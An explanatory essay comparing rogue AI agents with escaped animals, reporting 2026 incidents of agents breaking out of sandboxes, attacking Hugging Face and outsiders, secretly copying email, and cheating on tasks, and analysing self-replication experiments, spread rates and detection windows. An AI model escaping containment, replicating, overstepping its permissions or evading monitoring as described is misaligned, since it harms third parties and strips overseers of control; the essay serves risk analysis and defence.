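# Rogue AI agents compared with escaped animals: where the comparison fails

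## What does it mean to call an AI agent stray, feral or wild?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so it can work through a task over many steps instead of answering one question. During 2026, agents under test at several large AI companies got out of the environments their developers had built for them, and some broke into other organisations' computers. Writers on the subject often compare such agents to animals. In TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, researchers warn of AI systems that reproduce and adapt as pests do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, likened a spreading population of small models to a swarm of fruit flies, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech news report. Human Progress' essay *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*,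 which takes the other side of the argument, treats today's AI as livestock, bred by people and still on the farm.

Rogue AI agents are AI systems that act over many steps with no person in effective control of them, whether or not they mean harm. Comparing them with escaped animals draws on the experience of farmers, wardens and pest controllers, but some of the expectations that come from that experience may be wrong for software.

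### What an agent consists of

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers keep the file private and sell access. Others publish it as an open-weight model that anyone can download. Once people have downloaded copies, nobody can recall them.

A weights file does nothing in storage and needs compute, meaning processors and processor time, to act. A running copy is a model in operation, with its tools and its memory, and one file can support as many running copies as there is compute to run them. The hardware must also have enough memory to hold the model. When Anthropic's researchers tried Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model from Google, on cheap Android television boxes with 1 to 4 gigabytes of memory each, the model did not fit on one box, and they had to spread it over fifteen.

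The agent is a fairly simple program around the model. Newport's *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* describes it as a loop that keeps prompting the model for a next step. If the loop runs long enough, the prompt becomes so cluttered that the model may lose track of what it is doing, so the program starts a second loop to handle a single step, and that loop can start others. This makes agents harder to count than livestock, because one loop can become twenty with no new weights file and perhaps no new machine.

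Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer where the agent's commands run. The model's weights normally sit on separate servers that do its computing. A contributor to the online discussion *But have the weights left the server* pointed out that this makes it much harder for a model to copy its own weights out of the company than to get out of its sandbox, partly because developers can cap the amount of data that leaves their servers. The contributor added that in similar incidents at Anthropic, agents had reached the internet from the sandbox without hacking into other parts of the company.

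A goat that jumps a fence is entirely outside it, but an agent that leaves its sandbox still runs on its developer's processors, where the developer's staff can shut it down.

### Degrees of control

People control where domestic animals go, what they eat and whether they breed. The Human Progress essay gives most weight to breeding. In that essay, an animal is domestic if people choose its mates and feral if it escapes and regains its autonomy. House cats are only half domesticated by that standard, since most of them roam and choose their own mates. "Stray" and "wild" fit on the same scale, and each degree of control suggests a counterpart among AI agents.

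| Degree | Movement | Food | Breeding | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | A keeper confines or directs it | The keeper supplies it | The keeper decides | The agent stays within its permissions, on compute its operator pays for; people decide which copies start |
| Stray | Nobody directs it at present | Scraps, handouts and theft | Nobody prevents it, but no lasting population exists | The agent acts outside its permissions on compute that other people pay for, and starts no lasting copies of itself |
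| Feral | Nobody directs it | It finds its own | It breeds for generations without people | The agent obtains its own compute and sets up further running copies |
| Wild | Nobody directs it | It finds its own | People never bred its ancestors | None so far, since every model descends from one that people trained |

The scale measures an animal's relation to people, not its temperament. The mustangs of the American West are feral, however wild they look, because their ancestors were domesticated Spanish horses. A tiger that gets out of a zoo is still a wild animal, but no AI system was wild before people confined it. The difference could matter after an escape. An escaped pig descends from boars that fed themselves, and the essay concedes that breeding has never quite removed the wolf's traits from dogs, but a language model has no ancestors that lived without people to maintain them.

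The essay argues that AI is still domestic in terms of breeding because people decide which systems get built and released, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by itself. That still holds, but AI systems now do a growing part of the work of making the next model. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, from July 2026, reports that Anthropic attributes over 80% of its internal code to Claude, and that OpenAI increased the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. Whether natural selection could ever take over from human breeders, and so make AI feral in Darwin's sense, is disputed.

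Some AI agents reported as "rogue" are closer to domestic animals than to stray, feral or wild ones. Furze's *Rogue AI* mentions an Australian who lost a place on a gym waiting list to somebody else's AI assistant, and a government in the Asia-Pacific region that lost 2,500 personnel records to a swarm of open-source agents. The assistant had an owner, and resembles a dog whose owner lets it into the neighbour's garden. If people were directing the swarm, it was more like a trained attack dog.

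Much of the disagreement over the word "rogue" is about motive. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that an OpenAI agent that broke out of a test in July had not gone rogue, because it had cheated to complete a task the company had set it. Vishal Misra, a computing professor, made a similar argument to the Associated Press, blaming lax sandboxes and saying that the agents had done what their developers trained them to do (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*). In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom accepts this point but does not find it reassuring, because in the field's best-known thought experiment an AI told to make paperclips causes disaster by pursuing exactly the goal it was given.

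Defining these terms by control avoids having to settle whether an agent means harm. A bull on a motorway is out of control whether or not it is hostile. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI took the same approach in September, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, defining loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

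### What has happened, and what has not

In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) distinguishes four things that headlines treat as one: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in is unauthorised access to someone else's system. Breaking out is leaving the confines set by the developer. In a full escape, an agent would continue operating beyond its developer's reach. In an insider infiltration, it would work against its developer from within. As of 9 October 2026, Sourbut considered the first two to have already happened and the other two to be hypothetical "but perhaps nearby".

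In the best-documented case, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities, with its usual safeguards loosened. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents*, which draws on the two investigations published in August, reports that roughly 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation found a shared channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* adds that they ran code on dozens of its servers and gained full administrative access to one. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. They then attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure until 19 July, when OpenAI's monitoring flagged the activity and the company began shutting the runs down. On the scale above, these agents were strays because nobody was directing them, they relied on other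 people's machines, and they left no copies of themselves.

There were other break-outs. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had been using a secret message board throughout May and June and eventually reached the internet. Staff found the breach and cleaned up, but two days later the agents got out again unnoticed. The company's newest model also escaped a sandbox on 20 September.

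Agents have also gone after outsiders in government-run tests. The UK's AI Security Institute said that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had engaged in sustained, potentially harmful activity against real people and organisations, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*. Among other things, the models tried to trick people into adding malware to an open-source software project. The number of outsiders affected by agents is still unclear. In *What Also Happened*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes a notice in which OpenAI said it had told "dozens of third parties" about such activity and was still going through its records.

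Infiltration is hypothetical in that nobody has caught an agent doing it. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* uses the term "rogue deployment", which covers a copy of a model running unmonitored inside its own developer's data centre. Transformer's July article describes subtler possibilities, such as a model altering the code for experiments, hiding inconvenient results or steering researchers towards false leads. The closest animal comparison is the house mouse, which doesn't need to leave the building. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed a much smaller incident in which one of its agents, after a reset of its working memory, wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them.

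The remaining case is full escape, which raises the question of whether a population can sustain itself. ITWeb takes its test from researchers at the National University of Singapore and Berkeley, who describe a "self-sovereign" agent as one that earns revenue, holds the money in a wallet whose keys it controls, buys its own compute, and replicates in order to persist. In the table's terms, the money and compute are food and the replication is breeding. The July agents did none of these things, and somebody else was paying for every machine they used.

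ITWeb's writer maintains that all four can be bought today, so turning a misbehaving agent into a sovereign one takes procurement rather than research. That seems too quick, because a payment system that accepts an agent's money does not show that the agent can earn any. On iLands, a commercial platform where agents must pay for their own compute, 173 agents had gone dormant by September after running out of funds, according to Dagens PS's Swedish report *AI föder AI, medan agenter tigger pengar för ”överlevnad”*. One agent, Wren, wrote in its log on 29 September that it had resources for five more days and had earned nothing. These agents are also domestic, since a company runs their platform.

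The warnings about self-sustaining populations concern the near future. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked devices that act together. In its work on copying, published on 12 October, Anthropic completed a full cycle only on emulated devices, and it acknowledges that it has not publicly shown a replicator spreading among real consumer devices.

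The news of the following weeks did not supply a case either. When computer failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority in November, a cabinet secretary passed on a contact's theory that superintelligence was responsible. Investigators traced them to a router installation, a software bug and a network-capacity problem. On 30 November, Miner (2026) sorted the year's headlines in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*. He found a containment failure at OpenAI, misconfigured tests at Anthropic, a weakness in how the coding tool Cursor passed trust to its host computer, and one controlled study with decoy systems, none of which is a population living on its own.

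The public record up to the end of November 2026 contains no confirmed self-sustaining population of rogue agents. This is good evidence against a large population but weak evidence against a small one, since OpenAI's staff took weeks to notice agents on the company's own machines. An agent that seems ownerless can also turn out to have an owner. Volunteers found that agents on Tencent's cloud had made more than 2,600 attempts to pull data from a Chinese map service, and on 16 October Tencent's AI unit confirmed that the attempts came from an evaluation it had been running.

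### The growth rule

Whether strays become a feral population depends on arithmetic that biologists use for any living thing. In its simplest form:

dN/dt = (b − d)N

N is the number of individuals, and dN/dt is the rate at which that number changes. b is the rate of additions per head, mostly births, and d is the rate of losses per head. If b and d stay constant, a population that starts at N₀ is N₀e^((b − d)t) after time t. Setting e^((b − d)t) equal to 2 gives the doubling time, ln 2 / (b − d), where ln 2 is about 0.693.

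An imaginary colony of 40 feral cats adds 0.90 surviving kittens per cat each year (b) and loses 0.55 cats per cat (d). The difference is 0.35, so the colony doubles in 0.693 / 0.35, or about two years, and reaches 160 in four. If trappers raise the loss rate to 0.95, which means catching about sixteen cats in the first year, the difference becomes −0.05 and the colony shrinks, but it takes nearly fourteen years to halve. Whether the colony grows or shrinks, and how fast, depends on the difference between b and d.

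For rogue agents, N is the number of running copies outside anyone's control. Additions are the new copies that these copies set up and keep running. Losses are the copies that stop because somebody shuts them down, the money runs out or the machine fails. N falls when losses exceed additions, even if copying is very fast.

The rule needs two adjustments to fit AI agents. First, it needs a term, m, for newcomers from outside: dN/dt = (b − d)N + m. All 1,200 agents in the July incident count toward m, because OpenAI's own evaluation had started them, and b was zero as far as the investigators could tell. Second, the original rule implies that a population that falls to zero stays there, which is true of cats but not of an open-weight model, because anyone with the file can start the population again.

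The rule also treats b and d as constants, but in real animals they change with population size. Very small groups often do worse per head than larger ones, which biologists call the Allee effect. Crowded groups run short of food, and their growth slows as they approach the carrying capacity, the number of animals their surroundings can support in the long run.

### When the comparison supports a prediction

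An analogy between animals and agents supports a prediction only if the cause behind the prediction is present in both. A warden who hears that six rabbits have escaped may say there is no need to panic this week, because rabbits take time to mate, carry a litter and raise it. An agent has no pregnancy or childhood, so this reasoning does not apply to it. There may still be no need to panic, for instance if compute is scarce or a large file is slow to move, but those reasons do not depend on the comparison with rabbits. The prediction that escaped animals will dwindle without food does transfer to agents, because a running copy uses up compute as a living body uses up energy, provided that somebody can actually cut the supply.

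Comparisons with other software need the same checking. Michael Bailey, who studies internet worms and botnets at Georgia Tech, told Engadget for *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that calling Anthropic's system self-replicating was "somewhat of a misnomer", partly because it splits a model into pieces across several devices. A worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without a person's help, arrives whole on each machine, so conclusions about how worms spread may not hold for a system that arrives in fifteen parts.

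Experience with escaped animals suggests seven expectations about rogue agents:

1. Escapees multiply slowly enough to leave time to respond, because mating, pregnancy and growing up take weeks at the least and often years.
2. A handful usually dies out. Mates are hard to find, and one cold winter can finish the group.
3. Their wants are few and their behaviour is predictable, since body and instinct fix most of what an animal will do.
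4. Searchers can find them where they feed and shelter. An animal has to be somewhere, and it has to come back to eat.
5. Food and territory cap their numbers.
6. Removal works if it outpaces breeding and nothing re-enters, or in the symbols above, if d stays above b and m is zero.
7. An established population in time declines or settles, as predators and disease catch up with it and it eats through the easy food.

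## How fast can AI agents multiply compared with animals?

People who deal with escaped livestock usually have months or years before the numbers get out of hand. They tend to have less time with pigs than with most other animals. Wild boar have by far the highest reproductive potential of any hoofed animal relative to body weight, according to *Heavy Youngsters*, a study of female boar. Pigs are also a fair comparison for rogue AI agents because the wild herds of Texas began with escaped domestic pigs, according to Texas AgriLife Extension Service's *Feral Hog Population Growth, Density and Harvest in Texas* (2012).

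### What holds a pig population back

A sow carries a litter for 115 days and needs about three months after giving birth before she can conceive again, so she can have at most two litters a year. The computer model in *Ecological drivers of African swine fever virus persistence in wild boar populations* uses these figures and assumes six young per litter. Whether a young pig can breed depends more on its size than its age, and some reach the necessary 30 kg or so before they are six months old, according to *Variance in offspring sex ratio and maternal allocation*. Including pregnancy, a piglet born today could have its first litter in about ten months.

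A population in which each sow bears twelve young a year grows more slowly than that figure suggests, because half the young are male, some die, and the rest spend much of their first year growing. *Potential effects of incorporating fertility control into typical culling regimes* also models an uncrowded population, which multiplied each year by 1.3, 1.78 or 2.43, depending on how readily the sows conceived. The middle figure rests on field data. A population that multiplies by λ each year doubles in ln 2 / ln λ years, so the doubling times are 2.6 years, 14 months and 9 months.

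Texas seems to be at the slow end. Roel Lopez, who worked on an estimate of the state's hog numbers, told Beef Magazine that they grow by 18% to 20% a year and would take almost five years to double. (Compounding at those rates takes nearer four.)

According to *Estimates of maximum annual population growth rates (rm) of mammals*, ecologists can estimate a mammal species' maximum population growth rate from the age at which its females first breed, whichever branch of the mammals it belongs to. AI agents have no breeding age, and the delays in their growth depend on how they increase their numbers.

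### Three ways of adding an agent

An agent can copy its weights to a new machine and run them there. The new copy keeps running even if somebody switches off the old machine. Of the three routes, only this one resembles animals founding a colony in a new place. The agent needs access to its own weights, which in practice means that it was built on an open-weight model or has first stolen its weights from its developer.

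On a hosted service, an agent can start another running copy of itself in seconds by opening one more session, as any paying customer could. It can do this without copying the weights, which stay on the provider's servers. Money and the provider's limits on each account cap the number of copies. The provider can also stop every copy at once, as OpenAI did with its own runs in July.

Recruiting a system that is already running adds no copies, but it moves an agent from someone's control to no one's, or to another agent's. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Cohen and colleagues in which a piece of text spread from one AI application to the next, causing each to pass it on. The closest animal equivalent may be a herd of mustangs taking in a ranch mare, except that one message can reach thousands of systems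 in a moment. Like an infection, recruitment spreads quickly while many susceptible systems remain and slows once few are left.

All three count toward b in the growth rule when a rogue agent is responsible for them. The experiments on speed mostly concern the first.

### Copying a file and starting an agent

The time to copy a model is its size divided by the speed of the connection. A model with 27 billion numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up 54 gigabytes, or 432 gigabits because a byte has eight bits. At one gigabit per second, a good office connection, the transfer takes about 7 minutes. A one-terabyte model, with half a trillion numbers, takes about 2.2 hours. On a home connection a tenth as fast, the same transfers take 72 minutes and 22 hours.

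The common claim that AI can copy itself instantly is roughly true of a small model's file, especially inside a data centre, where connections are faster. But a copied file is more like a frozen embryo than a piglet, because it can't act until it is set up to run. The UK's AI Security Institute counts obtaining the weights as one part of replication, alongside deploying them on compute and obtaining the resources to keep going. A person or program has to find a machine with enough memory, install the software that runs the model, load the weights, start the agent program around them and check that it responds. Any of these steps can fail, and most take longer than the transfer.

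A new copy of an agent has everything its parent got from training as soon as it starts running, whereas a piglet has to learn where the water is. The parent keeps what it learns while running in its notes and working memory, and the copy gets this only if the parent passes it on. When Anthropic's researchers let a model with nine billion parameters hand its notes from one generation to the next, the share of successful set-ups rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%, according to Centrum.cz. A population of agents can therefore get better at copying itself in a few generations with no change to the weights. Pigs also pass on habits, but they can't give their young a complete record of their mistakes.

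### Palisade Research's experiments

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a security lab in Berkeley, published what they believe is the first demonstration of a model breaking into a machine and copying itself there from start to finish. They gave an agent one written instruction, to get into a second computer and set up a working copy of a model and its agent program, and then gave it no further help. The researchers had planted one weakness in each target and named the machine to attack, but the agent had to find the weakness itself. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

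Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs, or 6%. Opus 4.5, from November, succeeded in 16%, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 failed in all 132 of their runs, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33%. The best of four open-weight Qwen models, Qwen3.6-27B, also succeeded in 33% and needs only a single data-centre processor. Newer models have come out since, so the best systems of late 2026 would probably do better.

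The researchers calculated the percentages without the runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused 46 times out of 82, so it produced a working copy in only 15% of all its runs. Leaving refusals out makes sense for measuring ability, particularly since people can strip the safety training from an open-weight model, but it overstates how often a model would make a copy. The Claude and GPT models also ran on their developers' servers and could not reach their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. Only the Qwen models copied themselves, and the 81% measures how well Claude could set up another company's model on a hijacked machine.

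In these runs, copying the weights usually did not produce a working agent. Opus 4.5 gained full control of the target machine in all 37 runs that it did not refuse and transferred the weights in 32, but only 6 runs produced a working copy. Pan and colleagues reported a 70% success rate in 2025 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but their agent already had access to the second machine.

Air and colleagues tested whether copies could make further copies by starting Qwen3.6-27B once, on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy produced one in Finland, and the Finnish copy produced one in India. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was still working when the researchers ended the test. At this model's 33% success rate per attempt, three successes in a row would happen about once in 27 tries if the hops were independent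 and each was attempted only once. In a separate series on simulated machines, a larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of runs at the first hop, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. The targets differed from hop to hop, so the decline may reflect harder machines rather than worse copies.

Palisade then built a public simulator from its measured times and success rates. In it, Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. Starting from one copy, that is 13.7 doublings, or one about every 53 minutes. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of machines as vulnerable as those in the test and, as in the test, gives agents their targets. The researchers call the result an upper limit.

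If every copy made one attempt every 50 minutes, which is about what a hop took, and nobody ever shut one down, an 81% success rate would double the population in just under an hour. Even if defences cut the success rate to 5%, the population would still double every 12 hours. Better defences would slow the growth a great deal, but running out of machines would end it. Air and colleagues say that finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped to run the model is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, though they did not test that step. Their larger Qwen model needs about 119 GB of storage and two data-centre processors, which few servers on the open internet have.

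### What the critics dispute

The study's critics mostly accept its account of what happened but question how closely the test environments resembled a real network. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared the environments to soft jelly and told the Guardian that even a medium level of monitoring could make the outcome look much less frightening, according to Futurism. He also thinks that sending 100 GB across a company's network for each new machine would be far too easy to notice. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence told Live Science that a system as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly copy itself at present because it needs too many resources. He worries more about criminals using agents to speed up attacks they already know how to carry out.

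O'Reilly's point about noise holds best in an ordinary office, where a sudden 100 GB transfer stands out, but hardly any office computers could run the model. The machines that can are mostly in places where engineers routinely move large model files, as Air and colleagues point out, so the transfer is less conspicuous there. This makes detection harder for defenders, but the small number of suitable machines also leaves an agent with far fewer useful targets.

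A second laboratory result partly avoids the problem of copying large model weights. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that runs open-weight models on the machines it has taken over. A hijacked machine with good processors can do the model's computing for copies on weaker machines, so the weights need not be copied every time. In fifteen week-long trials on an isolated network of 33 machines, the worm spread to 20.4 machines on average and reached as many as seven generations, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Growing from one machine to about 21 in a week means doubling roughly every day and a half, some forty times slower than in Palisade's simulator. This is only a rough average, because growth must slow as a small network fills up. This network too was deliberately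 vulnerable. The doubling time is in the same range as the days that Anthropic expects on cheap home devices.

An agent that can copy itself but never does has a b of zero, however fast its connection, so b also depends on whether agents try. Palisade's agents copied themselves because people told them to. Air and colleagues note that UK AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations by December 2025, even as the measured ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% in two years. They also cite Zhang and colleagues, who gave models control of a computing cluster, put them under operational pressure and saw over half of them attempt to replicate.

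### Slammer spread faster with no intelligence

Computer worms multiplied faster than any of this over twenty years ago. Slammer, also called Sapphire, appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that it doubled every 8.5 seconds, around 370 times as fast as the agents in Palisade's simulator, and reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Slammer picked its targets at random and could do only one thing. An older worm, Code Red, doubled every 37 minutes in 2001, which was also faster than the simulated agents.

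Size explains much of the difference. Slammer was 376 bytes long, and a 54 GB model is more than 140 million times larger. Slammer also needed no special hardware, since any machine with the flaw could run it. Planning also slows an agent down, because it must inspect a machine before deciding what to do with it.

Slammer's growth slowed after about three minutes because its own traffic had filled the connections. Soon afterwards it also ran short of machines to infect. About 75,000 machines had the flaw it exploited, and if it had kept doubling every 8.5 seconds, it would have reached them all in under two and a half minutes.

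### The time defenders have

| Population | Doubling time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Feral pigs, Texas | 4 to 5 years | Lopez's estimate in Beef Magazine |
| Wild pigs, fastest modelled case | About 9 months | *Potential effects of incorporating fertility control into typical culling regimes* |
| Worm run by AI models, 33-machine test network | About a day and a half | Week-long trials by Guan and colleagues |
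| Agents in Palisade's simulator | About 53 minutes | The Decoder's report, unlimited targets |
| Slammer worm, 2003 | 8.5 seconds | Moore and colleagues |

Whether these times are dangerous depends on how quickly defenders notice and act. By the growth rule, if each copy produces a new one every T hours on average, the number of copies falls only if defenders stop them, on average, less than T hours after they start. T is about an hour under Palisade's conditions for Opus 4.6, and would be about 17 hours if only 5% of attempts succeeded. A warden managing a herd of pigs has most of a year before this year's piglets have litters of their own.

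Air and colleagues put the median time for a company to discover an intrusion at 10 days, based on a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant. The figure is old and covers all break-ins, including ones that move very little data. An agent that moves 100 GB at a time may be detected sooner. But OpenAI took days to catch the July agents on its own infrastructure, which it had good reason to watch.

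In ten days, even the fastest-growing pig population in the table grows by about 2.5%. At the rate in Palisade's simulator, AI agents would double 273 times in that period and outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. They would run out of machines in the first day or two, so the simulator can't predict growth over ten days. At the pace of Guan and colleagues' worm, one copy would become about eighty, which seems a more useful figure for planning. People would have some time to respond, though much less than they are used to having with animals.

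*Inside the Slammer Worm*, by Moore, Paxson and colleagues, concluded that the worm spread too fast for people to respond effectively. Agents that multiply over hours or days give defenders time to respond, but stopping them is harder if defenders start late. A provider that discovers eighty extra sessions on one customer's account can close the account. If eighty copies are running on eighty hijacked machines, in several countries and under different owners, defenders have to find them one by one, and any copy they miss can start multiplying again.

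## Does a small escaped group die out, as animals often do?

A single rabbit that trappers miss usually can't start a new colony. Most animals and plants that arrive somewhere new leave no lasting population. About 10% of weeds establish themselves, and conservationists, who choose a site to suit the species, establish a population no more than about 30% of the time, according to *Time-lag in extinction dynamics in experimental populations*. Whether a handful of agents would also die out depends on which of the reasons small groups of animals die out apply to software.

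### Why small groups of animals fail

Animals in a small group may not find mates. A female is ready to mate for only a limited time, and in a thinly populated area she may not meet a male in that time.

When a few animals start a population, their young have mostly relatives to breed with. In bees, a female that mates with a male sharing her version of the sex-determining gene produces sterile males in place of some of her daughters. One wild bee species nevertheless established itself from a single mated female. *Successful Biological Invasion despite a Severe Genetic Load* reports simulations of such a start, in which the population had a good chance of either dying out or surviving, but its risk of extinction was negligible once it had lasted two generations.

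Small groups are also more exposed to bad luck. A pair of birds may raise four sons and no daughters, or a storm may destroy the only nest. Such accidents average out among thousands of birds.

The Allee effect, named after the American ecologist Warder Allee, has causes besides scarce mates. One is cooperation in hunting, foraging and defence, according to *Simulating the dynamics of dispersal and dispersal ability in fragmented populations*. Living in a large group can also protect animals, because predators can eat only so many at a time.

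A weak Allee effect slows a small group's growth. A strong one makes the group shrink when its numbers are below a threshold, even where conditions are good, as *The spread of non‐native species* explains. Pest controllers can use this, because a population that they push below its threshold may die out without further work. *Demographic and Component Allee Effects in Southern Lake Superior Gray Wolves* also separates an effect on one part of an animal's life, such as breeding, from an effect on the growth of the whole population. Wolves might breed less often when they are few and still increase, because more of them survive.

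According to *Critical patch size generated by Allee effect in gypsy moth*, field evidence for Allee effects is thin, mainly because animals in sparse populations are hard to find. The evidence that founder numbers matter is much better. In *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, Cassey, Delean and colleagues (2018) pooled 56 studies of introduced plants and animals and found that larger founding groups were more likely to last. In eleven experiments, a tenfold increase in founders multiplied the odds of success by about eleven. Most of the improvement came between 10 and 100 founders.

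Researchers disagree about how much the number of animals released matters. Moulton and Cropper (2019), in *Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions*, examined records of 832 bird releases and found that among groups of two to ten, extra birds made no difference. Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues (2020) re-analysed the same records in *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations*. They replied that success is low across all very small groups, with 64 of the 227 smallest (28%) establishing themselves, so a comparison has to include large groups. They found a strong relationship between group size and success across the full range.

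That reply seems right, but the effect is weaker in the bird records than in the experiments. Blackburn and colleagues' estimate, adjusted for the kind of bird and the place, implies that ten times as many founders multiplied the odds of establishing a population by about 2.6. They accept that many releases failed because the places were unsuitable, and that even a large group can't make up for that.

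### An animal that needs no mate

The marbled crayfish is all female, and its eggs develop without fertilisation. It was first found in the German aquarium trade in 1995, and every known marbled crayfish probably descends from a population that began that year, according to *Genome analysis of the monoclonal marbled crayfish reveals genetic separation*. People brought it to Madagascar around 2005. By 2017 it occupied about 100,000 square kilometres there, as Andriantsoa, Tönges and colleagues (2019) report in *Ecological plasticity and commercial impact of invasive marbled crayfish populations in Madagascar*. They found it in a pond near sea level, in the highlands and in a rice field with water at 37 °C.

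The crayfish are nearly genetically identical, which should make it harder for them to adapt, but so far they have kept spreading. A single animal can start a population, so they are easy to stock, and Malagasy farmers raise and sell them despite a ban on transporting them alive. People are therefore partly responsible for how fast the crayfish have spread.

An agent resembles the crayfish more than the rabbit because one copy can set up another without a partner. In Palisade's test, a chain of copies across four countries began with a single agent. Inbreeding isn't a problem for agents either, because a weights file stays the same however many times an agent copies it. Identical copies do share weaknesses, but so do the crayfish. A small group of agents could still fail through bad luck or the loss of cooperation, as small groups of animals do.

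### How much luck matters

Suppose each member of a group adds new members at rate b and disappears at rate d, as in the growth rule, independently of the others. If b is no larger than d, the group will eventually die out. If b is larger, the group grows on average but may still die out after a bad start.

The chance of this for a single founder, x, follows from what happens to it first. With probability d/(b + d) it disappears before adding anything, and the line ends. With probability b/(b + d) it adds a member first. There are then two members, each of whose lines dies out with probability x, so both do with probability x². Therefore:

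x = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)] x²

The equation has two solutions, 1 and d/b, and d/b is the right one when b is larger than d. A group of n founders dies out only if all n lines do, so the chance of that is (d/b)^n. Biologists use the same formula for dividing cells. In an example in *Cell Population Growth Kinetics in the Presence of Stochastic Heterogeneity*, a line that starts from one cell, with a division rate fifty times its death rate, has a 2% chance of dying out.

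| Additions compared with losses | One founder dies out | Ten founders die out | A hundred founders die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| b is twice d | 50% | 0.1% | practically never |
| b is 10% above d | 91% | 39% | 0.007% |
| b is 2% above d | 98% | 82% | 14% |

This also applies to agents, because the formula contains only additions and losses. If an agent tries once an hour to copy itself and succeeds one time in three, while defenders stop each copy after six hours on average, then b is twice d. A single escaped agent of this kind and its copies have an even chance of dying out, but ten such agents would almost certainly start a growing population.

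Chance alone can't easily explain why so many of the bird releases failed. For groups of ten birds to fail 72% of the time purely by chance, births would have to exceed deaths by only about 3%, and so close a balance is unlikely across hundreds of releases all over the world. Many of the birds must have been in places where their numbers could not have grown, or in groups so small that each bird did worse than it would have in a larger group.

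The effective number of founders in a group of escaped AI agents depends on how many of them a single action can remove. Ten sessions on one customer's account are little better than one founder, because closing the account would stop them all. Ten copies on ten hijacked machines are closer to ten founders.

Most of the danger comes early. When b is twice d, a lone copy starts with a 50% risk of dying out, but if it grows to a group of ten, the remaining risk is 0.1%. Gusset, Müller and Grimm (2012) make a similar distinction in *Establishment probability in newly founded populations*. Their method for working out how many African wild dogs to release separates a new group's chance of getting established from its risk of dying out afterwards.

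If only chance is at work and conditions are equal, ten escapes of one agent are as likely to leave a lasting population as one escape of ten. This is no longer true under an Allee effect, where small groups do worse than chance alone would predict. Ecologists sometimes represent the effect with an exponent, c, as in *Translating macroecological models to predict microbial establishment probability*, which concerns bacteria that farmers add to their land. In that paper's formula, n founders succeed with probability 1 − q^(n^c), where q is the chance that a single founder fails. When c is 1, the formula describes pure chance, and when c is larger, it includes an Allee effect. Suppose a hundred founders have a 63% chance of success. Ten founders then have a chance of nearly 10% if c is 1, but only 1% if c is 2.

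### Cooperation as a substitute for mates

Allee's early work was on cooperation rather than mating. In 1932 he and Edith Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) argue that cooperation could create a strong Allee effect among agents too, because a large group may be able to break into systems that a small group can't.

The first step is to define what to count. A unit is a running AI system that can help to add further units. Machines, processes and copied weights files don't count. A main agent and its subagents are one unit if they act as one system, so that one loop isn't counted as twenty. A unit can join by any route, including recruitment or someone starting another session with stolen account credentials.

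In their model without cooperation, every unit makes its own attempt to add others in each period of length τ. An attempt succeeds with probability q. A success adds κ units on average, and a fraction μ of the existing units disappears in each period. This gives:

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

This is the growth rule again, with b equal to κq/τ and d equal to μ/τ. The population grows if q is above μ/κ and shrinks if q is below it. If each success adds one unit and a fifth of the units disappear in each period, the threshold is 20%. An agent that succeeds 33% of the time, as Qwen3.6-27B did with targets that Palisade had picked for it, would increase in number, but one that succeeds 5% of the time would not. The size of the group doesn't affect whether it grows, because doubling the group doubles both additions and losses.

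With cooperation, the whole group makes one joint attempt in each period. Its chance of success, p(N), depends on the size of the group, and a success adds κ units for every existing member:

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

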